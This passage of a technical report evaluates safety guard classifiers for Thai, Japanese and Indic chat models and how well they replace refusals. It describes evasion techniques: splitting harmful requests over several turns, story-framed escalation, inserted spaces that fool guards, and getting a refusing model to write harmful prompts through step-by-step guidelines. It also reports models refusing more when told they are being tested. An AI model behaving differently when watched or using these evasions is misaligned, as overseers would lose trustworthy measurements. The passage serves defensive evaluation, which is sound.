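A refusal is a reply, so the model can explain the problem, answer the safe part of a request or suggest something else. OpenAI trains its models to do this with a method it calls safe completions. The model may give a partial or general answer that leaves out details that could be unsafe (OpenAI, *Helping people when they need it most*, 2025). It can also use everything said earlier in the conversation. A standard block replaces the reply with the same message, whatever the user said.

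An input filter can make a well-trained model less helpful, because it blocks the prompt before the model can refuse well. *日本語LLMのガードレール構築に向けて* ("Towards building guardrails for Japanese LLMs"; Kaneko, 2025) lists what to do after a refusal among the unsolved problems of guards. Besides blocking a prompt, the software can log it, send it to a person for review or pass it to a more careful model.

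Guards also have practical advantages over refusals. Developers can update a guard without retraining the chat model, and the same guard can screen any model, so projects such as Typhoon and Swallow could keep theirs when they switch upstream models. Arai and colleagues extended chakoshi by writing new categories in plain language. It caught none of 31 medical questions before they added a category for such questions, and 87% afterwards. For the vaguer category of emotional dependence on AI, detection rose from zero to 67%.

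### A user who mentions self-harm

OpenAI trains ChatGPT to withhold self-harm instructions from users who say they want to hurt themselves, and to acknowledge their feelings. It also trains the model to refer users in the United States or Britain to a crisis line, and users elsewhere to an international directory of helplines. As a second layer, classifiers block replies that break these rules.

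Under Meta's current list, the user's message shouldn't count as a violation, because the category covers content that enables, encourages or excuses self-harm. A guard that reacts to the topic alone may flag it anyway, and the software would then give a stock message to someone who needs an answer. Under the original guidelines from Inan and colleagues, any reply to a person who expresses an intention to self-harm is inappropriate unless it links to health resources, so an output filter that follows this rule could replace a supportive reply with a colder one.

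Developers can reduce the damage by using Llama Guard's output, which includes a code for the category it detects. When the code is for self-harm, the software can show a Thai or Japanese crisis line. The user then gets a referral, but not the conversation that might follow. If the message passes the filter, the quality of the answer depends on the adapted model, which may have lost the training that taught the original to respond with care.

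The official chat model is also an imperfect standard. OpenAI reports that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, and that its classifiers sometimes failed to block content because they rated it as less serious than it was. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a later update that trained the model to notice warning signs that build up gradually. The update improved safe responses by 50% in OpenAI's tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm.

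### A question about drug policy

Suppose a student asks whether decriminalising cannabis leads more people to use it. The original Llama Guard guidelines prohibit statements that encourage or help people to produce, sell or consume drugs illegally, and Meta's newer list gives making and trafficking narcotics as examples of drug crime. The question is acceptable under both, but whether it passes depends on how well the guard distinguishes the subject of a message from the user's intention, since a dealer and a student may use the same words.

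Training data can help with this. The HaloGuard team wrote a harmless counterpart for every harmful subcategory, keeping the topic and vocabulary and changing only the purpose. The Qwen team also used pairs, such as a question about making a bomb and one about making a cake. This pair trains the guard not to treat "how to make" as a warning sign, but it doesn't help a student whose question has to mention drugs. HaloGuard's pairs are better suited to that problem.

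Even an accurate guard has trouble with a mixed request. If the student also asks how people extract cannabis oil at home, a model with good refusals can discuss the policy research and decline to give instructions. An input filter can only pass or block the whole message. If it blocks the message, the student loses a legitimate answer, and if it passes the message, the adapted model has to decline the extraction question itself.

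### A harmful aim spread over several turns

A user can also split a harmful request into steps that look innocent. 五十里, 福田 and colleagues (2026), in *JMT-Safety*, built a Japanese benchmark of such conversations. They used eight attack methods to turn the 1,800 questions in AnswerCarefully, the dataset behind the human ratings above, into 12,409 conversations of two or three user messages each. They then tested 23 models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored each conversation on the same five-point scale the human raters used, with 1 or 2 again counting as harmful.

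All six models that the researchers highlight gave harmful replies more often over several turns. The full results include two pairs of upstream and adapted models:

| Model | Harmful replies, single question | Harmful replies, several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 32.7% | 39.4% |
| Llama 3.3 Swallow 70B Instruct | 6.6% | 25.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 8.3% | 24.3% |
| Qwen2.5 Bakeneko 32B Instruct | 20.2% | 38.9% |

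Swallow was safer than Meta's model, but Bakeneko, a Japanese model from the Qwen2.5 family, was less safe than Qwen's. This fits the earlier evidence that adaptation has no consistent effect. Swallow's rate rose almost fourfold over several turns, so a test with single questions would have made it seem to refuse much more reliably than it does. gpt-oss-120b had the lowest rate over several turns, 7.0%, but it was also the judge and wrote many of the attacks, so that figure may be too low. On a sample of replies, its verdicts matched the majority of three human raters 82% of the time, slightly more often than the raters matched each other.

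A guard can miss a harmful request if it doesn't see the earlier conversation. If a user asks what phishing is and then asks how to do "it", the second message contains nothing harmful on its own. Llama Guard judges only the last message, but Meta's template has room for the whole conversation, so the guard can connect "it" to phishing if the developer supplies the earlier turns. The ready-made code described on Mozilla.ai's *Llama Guard* page, however, passes the guard only one prompt and, optionally, one reply. An input filter used that way would probably let the second question through. An output filter has a better chance of catching the exchange, since the reply would describe how to run the scam.

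Other attacks disguise the reply as well. In one, the user asks for a story that includes a murder, then for more detail about the killing to make it realistic. This attack drew harmful replies 35% of the time on average across the six highlighted models, with little difference between them. 五十里 and colleagues tested chat models without separate guards, so their results don't show how many of these replies a guard would catch. A developer could find out by running a guard on the same conversations.

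The benchmark's scale also reflects the difference between blocking and refusing. Since a safe but useless reply scores 3, a system that answered everything with a stock message would average about 3 with no harmful replies. Swallow averaged 3.97 over several turns, even though a quarter of its replies were harmful. Neither the average score nor the share of harmful replies is therefore enough on its own to judge a substitute for refusals.

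### Four conditions for a full substitute

A guard fully replaces an adapted model's lost refusals if it meets four conditions:

1. It stops the same harm. On the same prompts in the same language, the adapted model with its guard has an attack success rate no higher than the official chat model's. This should hold for each type of harm, because an equal average could hide more help with fraud behind fewer insults.
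2. It preserves the same legitimate help. The system doesn't turn away more harmless requests than the official model does, and people with mixed or sensitive requests get answers that are as useful.
3. It holds up as well under pressure. The first comparison gives the same result when users rephrase, disguise or split up their requests. Testers have to attack the model and guard together, since a prompt that gets past one may fail against the other.
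4. It is present wherever the model runs. An optional guard works only where someone has installed it and left it on.

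## How accurately guards detect harm in Thai, Japanese and Indic languages

The first two of these conditions depend on a guard's recall and false positive rate in the language people use. Guards made for Thai, Japanese and Indic languages usually score well above Llama Guard 3, an older English-centred guard, but they still miss much harmful content. SEA-Guard, which did best on Thai prompts, caught 92% of harmful prompts on general subjects and 76% of those Thai speakers wrote about local subjects. It caught only half of the harmful or sensitive replies about breaking Thai norms. For Japanese and Indic languages, developers mostly publish F1 scores, which don't show either rate. The teams that built the guards also ran most of the tests, often on material they had made themselves.

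### Typhoon2-Safety

SCB 10X released Typhoon2-Safety in December 2024 as the guard for Typhoon 2. It is small, at 279 million parameters, and still in development, according to SCB 10X's *Model Card for Typhoon Safety Model*. Its training data includes WildGuard, an English collection of harmful and harmless prompts and replies, and a Thai translation of the whole collection. The rest is new text on 23 subjects that are sensitive in Thailand, such as the monarchy, gambling, cannabis and military coups.

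Pipatanakul and colleagues produced the new text in six steps. They chose the subjects, divided them into subtopics and had a language model write about each subtopic from a template. A language model then rated the harm in each text from 1 to 10, following written guidelines, and texts that scored above 5 counted as harmful. Finally, a language model translated the texts, producing about one Thai text for every four in English. The team had first asked a model simply to classify each text, but the ratings worked much better and let them adjust the cut-off.

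The finished training set has 235,671 examples, half of them harmful. A language model labelled the examples on Thai subjects, so the labels may not match what Thai readers consider harmful.

These are the F1 scores on Thai text, with random guessing for comparison:

| Test | Typhoon2-Safety | Llama Guard 3 8B | Llama Guard 2 8B | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 71.6 | 61.4 | 64.0 | 24.5 |
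| HarmBench | 80.0 | 37.5 | 75.5 | 46.6 |
| SafeRLHF | 58.8 | 42.4 | 46.1 | 50.4 |
| BeaverTails | 76.5 | 65.3 | 65.0 | 53.0 |
| XSTest | 81.0 | 85.7 | 85.1 | 26.6 |
| Thai subjects | 88.5 | 48.1 | 45.8 | 50.9 |
| Average | 76.1 | 56.7 | 63.6 | 42.0 |

Typhoon2-Safety averages 76.1, far above Llama Guard 3's 56.7, but the last test in that average favours Typhoon2-Safety. The team made that test by setting aside a fifth of the texts on each Thai subject, so the same pipeline wrote, labelled and translated both the training and the test material. Without that test, Typhoon2-Safety averages 73.6, Llama Guard 3 58.5 and Llama Guard 2 67.1. Typhoon2-Safety's lead over Llama Guard 2 falls by about half, from 12.5 points to 6.4.

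Llama Guard 3 is also an unusually weak rival here because its score on one test, the HarmBench set of attacks on chat models, fell from 84.7 in English to 37.5 in Thai. The older Llama Guard 2 lost only two points. WildGuard's English-trained guard did even worse, averaging 76.5 in English and 33.4 in Thai.

An F1 score can mean little without a baseline, as the SafeRLHF row shows. Random guessing scores about 50 on this test, which implies that about half of the items are harmful. A guard that flagged every item would then have a recall of 100%, a precision of about 50% and an F1 of about 67, well above Typhoon2-Safety's 58.8. Llama Guard 3 1B, a smaller version, scored 66.7, so it may have been flagging nearly every item.

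Ukarapol and colleagues trained the encoder ThaiSafetyClassifier to stand in for their two AI judges, and its accuracy measures how often it agrees with those judges, not with Thai readers.

### How SEA-Guard learned from synthetic data

*SEA-Guard* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) presents three guards, with 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters, for eight languages including Thai and Tamil. The two smaller ones start from SEA-LION models that AI Singapore adapted from Qwen, and the largest starts from Gemma 3. The team chose these models because they did well on tests of Southeast Asian languages and cultures. The kind of local training that may weaken a chat model's refusals can therefore be useful in a guard.

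To make a training example, software picks a country, one of 53 subjects, a type of request and a target label (safe, sensitive or harmful). A language model expands these choices into detailed guidelines, much like instructions for human annotators. The guidelines make the prompts more varied. They also reduce refusals, because the model that writes the prompts often refused direct requests for harmful ones but would follow a step-by-step guideline. This model writes each prompt in English and in a local language, in the voices of six people, from a local child to a foreign visitor. Four models, including the one that wrote the prompts, then reply to them.

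A language model rates each text ten times on a five-step scale from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful), and the average rating determines the label. If six ratings are "sensitive" (0.5) and four are "sensitive-harmful" (0.75), the average is 0.6, which falls between 0.33 and 0.66, so the text is labeled sensitive. Averaging lets the label reflect uncertainty that a single rating would not show.

The team then discarded prompts that didn't match the requested label or belonged to the wrong country. It also removed examples that a simple word-counting program could classify with confidence. In synthetic safety data, harmless prompts are often questions and harmful ones are often commands, so a guard can score well by learning this difference in grammar. About 870,000 examples per language remained.

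Thirty-two native speakers checked 100 examples each. They rated 79.5% as good and 12.3% as awkwardly written but correctly labelled. The other 8.2% were both poorly written and poorly labelled, and most of those were in Burmese. Only two of the 32 speakers checked Thai.

### A human-checked test for Southeast Asia

Much of the same team also built the main test. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, describe 21,640 prompts and replies in eight languages, all checked by people. The benchmark has three parts:

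- General prompts and replies come from existing English test sets. Annotators corrected a machine translation of each one.
- Native speakers chose local subjects and wrote one safe and one harmful prompt about each.
- Requests for content start from lists of things not to do in each country. They ask a model to encourage such behaviour, explain how to do it or present it as acceptable. GPT-4o wrote the replies, and four annotators labelled each pair.

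An item counts as "sensitive" if the annotators had no clear majority. When testing guards, the team treats sensitive replies as harmful but sensitive prompts as safe, since a model can still answer them with care.

The main measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots a guard's precision against its recall as its threshold varies. A perfect guard scores 100, and random guessing scores roughly the percentage of items that are harmful. The score shows how well a guard ranks harmful items above harmless ones, but it doesn't measure how well the guard works at the threshold a developer uses.

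On the cultural parts of the benchmark, the 12-billion-parameter SEA-Guard scores 80.0 for prompts and 74.3 for replies, according to Tasawong and colleagues' table. Their text gives 79.5 and 75.2, but the table's averages match the individual scores beside them, so they are probably correct. By the table's figures, SEA-Guard is 2 points ahead of the best rival on prompts, Google's 27-billion-parameter ShieldGemma, and 1.5 points ahead of Qwen3Guard 8B on replies.

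### What the Thai scores mean in practice

Recall, the share of harmful prompts a guard flags, matters more for a developer deciding whether a guard can replace refusals. The SEA-Guard paper doesn't list recall, but it can be calculated from the published F1 scores and false positive rates. F1 is twice the number of correct flags, divided by the number of flagged items plus the number of harmful items. The Thai test uses 420 prompts written by native speakers, half of them harmful. SEA-Guard's false positive rate of 1.4% means it wrongly flagged 3 of the 210 harmless prompts. Its F1 of 85.5 then implies 159 correct flags, because 2 × 159 / (159 + 3 + 210) = 0.855. Its recall is therefore 159 out of 210, or 76%.

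The same calculation gives these results for Thai text, with recall first and the false positive rate second:

| Thai test | Llama Guard 3 8B | Qwen3Guard 8B | SEA-Guard 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General prompts | 71%, 11.6% | 86%, 23.9% | 92%, 29.1% |
| Native speakers' prompts on local subjects | 36%, 1.4% | 68%, 2.9% | 76%, 1.4% |
| Requests for content that breaks Thai norms | 51%, 14.4% | 79%, 38.1% | 91%, 37.4% |
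| General replies | 63%, 5.7% | 90%, 23.5% | 88%, 22.9% |
| Replies that break Thai norms | 18%, 2.9% | 36%, 0.0% | 50%, 5.8% |

SEA-Guard is clearly better than Llama Guard 3 at finding harm, but it raises far more false alarms on general text. A false-alarm rate of 29% would make a public chatbot very frustrating to use. Ordinary traffic would probably produce fewer false alarms, because the English sets behind the general prompts include harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. On the harmless prompts that Thai speakers wrote, the rate was 1.4%.

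A different threshold would prevent some of these errors. On native speakers' prompts, SEA-Guard's area score is 98.1, so it ranks nearly all the harmful prompts above the harmless ones, yet it misses a quarter of the harmful ones at its default threshold. A lower threshold would catch more of them with few extra false alarms. It would also raise the false-alarm rate on general prompts, which is already 29%, so a developer has to choose the threshold using prompts like those the chatbot will receive. Tasawong and colleagues found that the F1 scores of Llama Guard 3 and a smaller ShieldGemma peaked at a threshold of about 0.1, not the usual 0.5.

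Guards have more trouble with replies than with prompts. SEA-Guard missed half of the harmful or sensitive replies about Thai norms. Llama Guard 3 misjudged more than 99% of the pairs in which a harmful reply followed a harmless prompt, usually calling both safe. It seems to infer much of a reply's harmfulness from the prompt, so it could miss dangerous advice that an adapted model gives in answer to an innocent question.

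Tasawong and colleagues report that scores fell by 5 to 6 points from English to the local languages across all the guards they tested. The drop from native speakers' prompts to requests for culturally harmful content was much larger, about 36 points. Part of that drop occurs because an equally good guard scores lower when a smaller share of the items is harmful. About half of the native speakers' prompts are harmful, but the published false positive rates imply that only 76 of the 215 requests about Thailand are, and 8 of the 215 about Myanmar. Recall doesn't depend on this share, and in Thai it is lower for replies than for requests.

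Instructing a guard to consider local norms helps only if the model has learned those norms. The team added such an instruction to three general chat models used as guards. On requests in local languages, the score of a SEA-LION model adapted from Gemma rose by 7.3 points, while the scores of Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o fell by 2.7 and 1.5 points.

SEA-Guard also held up better than Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3 when testers inserted extra spaces into harmful text. This attack, which any user could try, lowered every guard's harm scores.

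### Ricoh's guard for Japanese

The office equipment company Ricoh built its guard on Llama 3.1 Swallow 8B Instruct, an adapted model that its developers had not tuned for safety. The first version, released in August 2025, checked only prompts. Ricoh (2025), in *LLM出力の有害判別に対応 リコー製ガードレールモデルをアップデート* ("Ricoh updates its guardrail model to detect harmful LLM output"), announced a version that also checks replies. The company trained it on several thousand of its own examples in 14 categories, such as violence, crime, discrimination and privacy. Ricoh compressed the guard to run on customers' own machines and planned to include it in a package for companies that keep their language model in-house.

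Ricoh reports that its guard has an F1 of 0.909 on inputs and 0.884 on outputs, compared with 0.538 and 0.541 for Llama Guard 3. The input test has 476 items, drawn from Ricoh's own data and AnswerCarefully, a public Japanese safety dataset. Ricoh made all 524 items in the output test. It also trained the guard on examples it made itself, presumably using the same definition of harm. A guard that follows a different policy would score lower on these tests even if it applied that policy perfectly.

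Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard are newer than Llama Guard 3 and make a better comparison for Ricoh's guard. Both came within 10 to 13 points of it without being trained on any of Ricoh's data. Ricoh's lead may be real, since training on Japanese examples should help, but its own tests can't show whether the guard detects harm better or just matches the company's labels more closely.

### An outside check in Japanese

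A public test from another company gives some idea of how much the choice of test matters. Kavumba, Bertolissi and colleagues at SB Intuitions, which builds Japanese language models, translated WildGuard's 1,725 test pairs of prompts and replies into Japanese for *WildGuardTestJP*, published in March 2026.

Many chat models refuse to translate harmful text because they misclassify the task as a harmful request. The team therefore chose a translation model that didn't refuse, and had it translate each text, criticise the translation and revise it. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, flagged 71 prompts and 111 replies as badly translated, and the team replaced nearly all of these with better translations from other models.

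Seven people then labelled 200 of the translated pairs. They agreed with the original English labels on 79.5% of the prompts and 87.5% of the replies. They also agreed with each other about as often as the raters of the English set had.

Three guards appear in both companies' results. These are the F1 scores on a scale of 100, with Ricoh's guard and one from SB Intuitions added:

| Guard | Ricoh's test, inputs | Ricoh's test, outputs | WildGuardTestJP, inputs | WildGuardTestJP, outputs |
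|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 53.8 | 54.1 | 67.1 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B (strict mode on WildGuardTestJP) | 78.3 | 78.1 | 87.9 | 77.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 80.5 | 77.6 | 87.4 | 77.7 |
| Ricoh's guard | 90.9 | 88.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Sarashina-wildguardjp 7B | not tested | not tested | 88.2 | 78.3 |

Llama Guard 3 comes last in both tests by a wide margin, so its weakness in Japanese doesn't depend on Ricoh's choice of test material. But all three guards scored 7 to 13 points higher on inputs in the outside test. Ricoh's guard, which scored 90.9 on its own test, might not improve as much, because its training data would no longer match the test data. Until someone runs it on WildGuardTestJP or a similar set, we can't tell whether it beats Qwen3Guard in general use.

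SB Intuitions' own guards, Sarashina-wildguardjp and a version built on Llama 3, have a similar advantage because Kavumba and colleagues trained both on a Japanese translation of WildGuard's training set and tested them on its test set. Their best scores still only matched those of the leading multilingual guards, so a Japanese developer may not need a Japanese guard. Qwen3 32B, a general chat model about four times the size of most of these guards, scored 83.2 on inputs and 75.3 on outputs with only an instruction to judge safety.

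All the guards did worse on adversarial prompts, which are written to disguise the user's aim. Llama Guard 3's score fell from 81.2 on plain prompts to 45.8 on adversarial ones, and Sarashina-wildguardjp's fell from 92.3 to 83.5. A single average score hides much of the difference between guards on adversarial prompts.

The main results do not include chakoshi, the Japanese guard from Arai and colleagues. Their tests on categories a customer might add give little evidence of its accuracy on fraud, violence or other standard harms.

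### IndicGuard and CultureGuard

IndicGuard, from June 2026, is the most specialised guard for Indian languages. Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) built it by fine-tuning Gemma 3 4B on English and ten Indic languages: Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati, Marathi, Punjabi, Tamil, Telugu, Kannada, Malayalam and Urdu. They used LoRA on two older graphics processors, so a small university or company could repeat the work. Given a list of 23 categories and a conversation, the guard classifies the prompt and the reply as safe or unsafe and lists any categories they violate.

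The data come from the existing Nemotron-Safety-Guard-Dataset-v3. The team used Google Translate to translate general and jailbreak examples from English and culture-specific examples from Hindi. Each language has about 25,000 training examples and 1,964 test examples, all produced this way.

Some of the results look questionable. One example is a request in Marathi for help with an essay supporting British rule in India, labelled unsafe for identity hate. The text recorded as the assistant's reply is in the voice of a student explaining that a teacher has forbidden the argument. A guard trained on such examples may block legitimate questions about history and learn less about what harmful replies look like.

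On the test set, IndicGuard's mean F1 across the eleven languages is 0.880 for prompts and 0.885 for replies. The results vary more by type of harm than by language:

| Test | Prompts | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| General harm | 0.867 | 0.869 |
| Culture-specific harm | 0.852 | 0.825 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.923 | 0.936 |
| All three, mean of eleven languages | 0.880 | 0.885 |
| All three, Hindi | 0.887 | 0.890 |
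| All three, Nepali (not in training) | 0.839 | 0.843 |
| All three, Konkani (not in training) | 0.753 | 0.781 |

The guard scored only about one point higher in English than in the average Indic language. In both the training set and the test set, the languages share largely the same items in translation, so this small gap shows that the guard handles Hindi produced by Google Translate nearly as well as English. It is little evidence of how well the guard handles Hindi typed in Latin letters or mixed with English, which is common online.

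These F1 scores are also not comparable with Typhoon2-Safety's. Bramhecha and colleagues average the F1 for safe items with the F1 for unsafe ones, so recognising harmless text raises a guard's score. They average recall the same way, which always makes it equal to plain accuracy. Neither figure shows what share of harmful items IndicGuard catches.

The main comparison is with CultureGuard, an earlier multilingual guard whose test design IndicGuard follows. On prompts in all languages together, IndicGuard leads by 0.881 to 0.819. On replies, the table shows a lead of 0.885 to 0.826, but it contains an error: for every language, CultureGuard's score for all three types of harm is identical, to four decimal places, to its score without jailbreaks. CultureGuard did much better on jailbreaks than on the other two types, so its true total is probably higher. Excluding jailbreaks for both guards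 reduces IndicGuard's lead on replies from about 6 points to 3.4.

In the detailed results of Bramhecha and colleagues, a guard trained on general data alone scored slightly higher in all eleven languages than a version with culture-specific data added. These results don't support their conclusion that the cultural data improved the guard. However, the two versions may have been tested on different items, in which case the comparison would not show whether the cultural data helped or hurt.

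### IndicGuard's XSTest figures

The claim most relevant to ordinary users is that IndicGuard never blocks harmless requests. It is based on XSTest, an English set of 250 harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as one asking how to kill a computer process, and 200 harmful prompts. Bramhecha and colleagues report that the guard flagged 0.00% of the harmless prompts and 58.57% of the harmful ones.

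The percentages in their table can't come from a test with 250 harmless prompts. They fit these counts exactly:

| Figure in the table | Reported | Matching count |
|---|---|---|
| All prompts judged correctly | 58.67% | 264 of 450 |
| All prompts flagged | 58.44% | 263 of 450 |
| Harmful prompts flagged | 58.57% | 263 of 449 |
| Harmful prompts let through | 41.33% | 186 of 450 |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 0.00% | 0 of 1 |

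Judging by the first two rows, the evaluation probably misread the labels in XSTest and counted 249 harmless prompts as harmful. A judgment is correct if the guard flags a harmful prompt or lets a harmless one through. If the guard flagged no harmless prompts, the difference between the two rows, 0.23 percentage points, is the share of harmless prompts in the test. That is one prompt in a set of 450, whereas 56% of the prompts in the real XSTest are harmless.

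If the team did run the standard 450 prompts, the guard flagged 263 of them. Even if it caught all 200 harmful prompts, it also flagged at least 63 of the 250 harmless ones, or 25%. If it caught only 80% of the harmful prompts, it flagged 103 harmless ones, or 41%. Neither the 0% nor the 58.57% can therefore be taken at face value, and the guard may well block too many harmless prompts. Rerunning the test with the correct labels would show whether it does.

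The paper also cites IndicGuard's nearly equal scores for prompts and replies as evidence that it doesn't overblock, but a guard that flags too many of both could still have equal scores.

### Why published scores flatter guards

Translated tests are the most common reason that scores overstate a guard's accuracy. They tend to keep the subjects of the English original and use the standard written language, which makes them easier for a guard trained on similar translations. SEA-Guard's Thai recall was 92% on translated general prompts but 76% on those that Thai speakers wrote from scratch. Bad translations can also lower scores by turning a harmful sentence into nonsense, so a translated test isn't always easier. Human correction removes most of those errors, but it doesn't add the local subjects missing from the English set.

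Drawing the training and test data from one source adds to the problem. *HaloGuard 1.0*, from July 2026, notes that prompts written freely by language models are tidier and more uniform than real ones, which inflates apparent accuracy, so its synthetic prompts imitate the style of real text. Its 0.8-billion-parameter guard averaged an F1 of 90.9 across seven public test sets from other teams, with a false positive rate of 4.3%. The 4-billion-parameter version scored 92.0 and 3.5%. These results are stronger evidence than scores on held-out synthetic data would be, but the seven sets are in English, so they are little guide to accuracy in Thai or Hindi.

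Guards follow different policies on what counts as harmful, which can make a guard look better or worse than it is. The sample code for Typhoon2-Safety includes a Thai question about whether e-cigarettes have any benefits. A guard made for Thailand might reasonably flag it, while Llama Guard, which follows Meta's list of harms, might reasonably let it through. Pipatanakul and colleagues acknowledge that such differences explain part of the gap in F1. People within one country can also disagree, as the annotators for SEA-SafeguardBench sometimes did about whether criticism of the Thai royal family was safe. Thai law makes it a crime to insult the family but not to criticise it.

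HaloGuard's developers reviewed the prompts labelled harmful that their own guard had missed, and judged most of them to be mislabelled. They may be right, since the Japanese raters often disagreed with WildGuard's labels, but an independent review would be more convincing.

The language or script itself can raise a guard's unsafe score. If training data use foreign scripts mainly to disguise harmful prompts, the guard can learn to treat the script as a sign of harm. HaloGuard's developers describe this risk and train their guard on both harmful and harmless examples in each of 46 languages. A guard with this fault would score very well on a test made only of harmful prompts.

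The results for Llama Guard 4, Meta's newer guard, on requests about Singapore show how large such an effect can be. By the same calculation as for Thai, its recall was 43% in English (18 of 42 harmful requests) and 95% in Tamil translation (40 of 42). But it also flagged 11% of the other requests in English and 90% in Tamil, so in Tamil it was rejecting nearly everything. Script can't be the whole explanation, because on requests about the Philippines its false positive rate rose from 12% in English to 50% in Tagalog, which uses the Latin alphabet. The guard may label text unsafe when it handles the language poorly. A developer can check for this by running the same harmless prompts through a guard in English and in the local language.

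## How good a guard must be to make up for the loss

The share of harmful answers a guard has to stop depends on how many refusals the adapted model has lost. If the model gives twice as many harmful answers as the official chat model, the guard has to stop half of them, and if it gives ten times as many, nine in ten. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's own guard stopped 51% of Llama 3's harmful answers in Thai and 71% in Hindi. A guard that good would make up for a doubling in either language, but not for a tenfold rise. No test of this kind appears to have been published for a model adapted to Japanese, Thai or an Indic language.

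### The break-even point

Let c0 be the share of harmful prompts to which the official chat model gives a harmful answer, and c1 the same share for the adapted model. Let r be the guard's catch rate: the share of the adapted model's harmful answers that the guard stops, by blocking either the prompt or the reply. The share of harmful prompts that still get a harmful answer is:

remaining rate = c1 × (1 − r)

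The guard restores the old level if this is no higher than c0, which means:

r ≥ 1 − c0 / c1

Suppose the official model answers 10% of harmful prompts and the adapted model 25%. The guard then has to catch 1 − 10/25, or 60%, of the harmful answers. If it catches 80%, only 5% of harmful prompts get a harmful answer, half the official model's rate. Here are some other invented cases:

| Official model (c0) | Adapted model (c1) | Catch rate needed | Rate left if the guard catches 80% |
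|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 17% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 25% | 60% | 5% |
| 10% | 50% | 80% | 10% |
| 2% | 25% | 92% | 5% |

A very safe official model is the hardest to match. In the last row, a guard that catches 80% still leaves 2.5 times as many harmful answers as the official model gave.

The share of harmful replies a guard must catch varies widely between real pairs of models. In the Japanese tests by 五十里 and colleagues, Bakeneko gave harmful replies to 20.2% of single questions and Qwen's own model to 8.3%, so a guard would have to catch 59% of Bakeneko's harmful replies to match Qwen's model. Over several turns the rates were 38.9% and 24.3%, which lowers the target to 38%. The target is lower only because Qwen's model also did badly over several turns, and such conversations may also be harder for a guard to classify. Swallow was safer than Meta's model in both tests, so it needs no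 guard to match Meta's model.

The formula compares an adapted model that has a guard with an official model that has none, but a bank choosing between them could put the same guard on the official model. If the guard also caught 80% of the official model's harmful answers, the rate would fall from 10% to 2%, compared with 5% for the adapted model with its guard. The adapted model would still be the riskier choice, even though the guard had restored the old level of safety.

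### Measuring the two rates

Small tests give only a very rough estimate of the break-even point. If the two models' rates are 10% and 25% on 200 prompts each, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate a guard needs is about 35% to 75%. With 2,000 prompts each, it narrows to between 53% and 66%. ThaiSafetyBench, with 1,954 prompts, is about the right size.

Models may also behave differently in a test than in use. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) measured how often four models refused harmful prompts in English and Indic languages when cues suggested either real use or a test. All four refused more often in every language when told outright that it was a test. In Hindi, Sarvam AI's Sarvam-M refused 80.4% of the prompts under the "deploy" cue and 92.5% under the explicit test cue.

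The break-even point depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so this matters mainly because models do not all change by the same factor. In Tamil, Qwen3-32B and Sarvam-M both refused 88.4% of prompts under the explicit test cue, but under the "deploy" cue Qwen3-32B refused 64.8% and Sarvam-M refused 80.4%. Qwen3-32B thus failed to refuse nearly twice as many prompts as Sarvam-M under the "deploy" cue, a difference that a tester who announced the test would have missed. Although Sarvam-M is not an adaptation of Qwen3, an upstream model and its adapted version could differ in the same way, so test prompts should look like ordinary use.

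### Why benchmark recall is not the catch rate

A benchmark measures a guard's recall on a fixed set of harmful items. The catch rate covers only the harmful answers that the adapted model gives, so it can be much lower or higher than the benchmark recall.

As in the earlier example of attack success rates, the result depends on whether the model refuses the prompts that the guard misses. Suppose a guard has a recall of 80% on 100 harmful prompts, and the adapted model would answer 25 of them. The guard's catch rate on those 25 is 20% if they include all 20 of its misses, and 100% if they include none. The break-even point of 60% lies between the two, so we can't tell from recall alone whether this guard is good enough.

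Errors can go in both directions. A prompt in obscure slang may get past both the model and the guard, which lowers the catch rate. But a model that has lost refusals also answers blunt requests, which are easy to flag and so raise the catch rate. Suppose that, of 100 harmful prompts, the official model answers 10, all of them disguised, and the adapted model answers the same 10 plus 15 blunt ones. A guard that catches 4 of the disguised prompts and 14 of the blunt ones has a catch rate of 40% on the official model and 72% on the adapted one.

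Meta's figures for Llama Guard 3 show how large the gap can be. Meta ran the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 with the guard as an input filter, as an output filter and as both, and reported how much each arrangement reduced the model's violations of its safety rules. These reductions are catch rates in the sense used here:

| Language | Input filter | Output filter | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 76% | 75% | 86% |
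| Hindi | 54% | 54% | 71% |
| Thai | 43% | 39% | 51% |

On labelled test data, the same guard's recall for replies was 93.1% in English and 80.5% in other languages. A Thai developer who assumed a catch rate of 80.5% would expect the output filter to make up for a fivefold rise in harmful answers. At the measured rate of 39%, it makes up for only about a 1.6-fold rise. Even if Thai is harder than the average language in the test data, that can't fully explain the gap, because the filter's catch rate was at most 60% in each of the seven languages other than English.

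These catch rates are for the answers of an official model that already refused many requests. For the reason given above, the same guard might catch a larger share of an adapted model's answers.

Recall also varies widely between benchmarks. Llama Guard 3 flagged 71% of the general harmful prompts in Thai in SEA-SafeguardBench. *CultureGuard* (2025) reports that the same model flagged 47.6% in English, 23.3% in Japanese and 22.3% in Hindi on XSafety. Part of the difference is probably due to different definitions of "harmful".

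How well an output filter works also depends on which model wrote the replies. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested nine guards on replies that ten chat models gave to disguised attacks. Llama Guard 3's F1 ranged from 60.0 on replies from Llama 2 to 91.2 on replies from Starling. A developer therefore needs to test the guard on the adapted model's own replies.

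A figure reported as recall may also be accuracy, as it was for IndicGuard. Ukarapol and colleagues report 84.4% for both the recall and the accuracy of their Thai classifier. Because 79.5% of their data is safe, a classifier that labelled everything safe would have an accuracy of 79.5%.

### When two filters miss the same things

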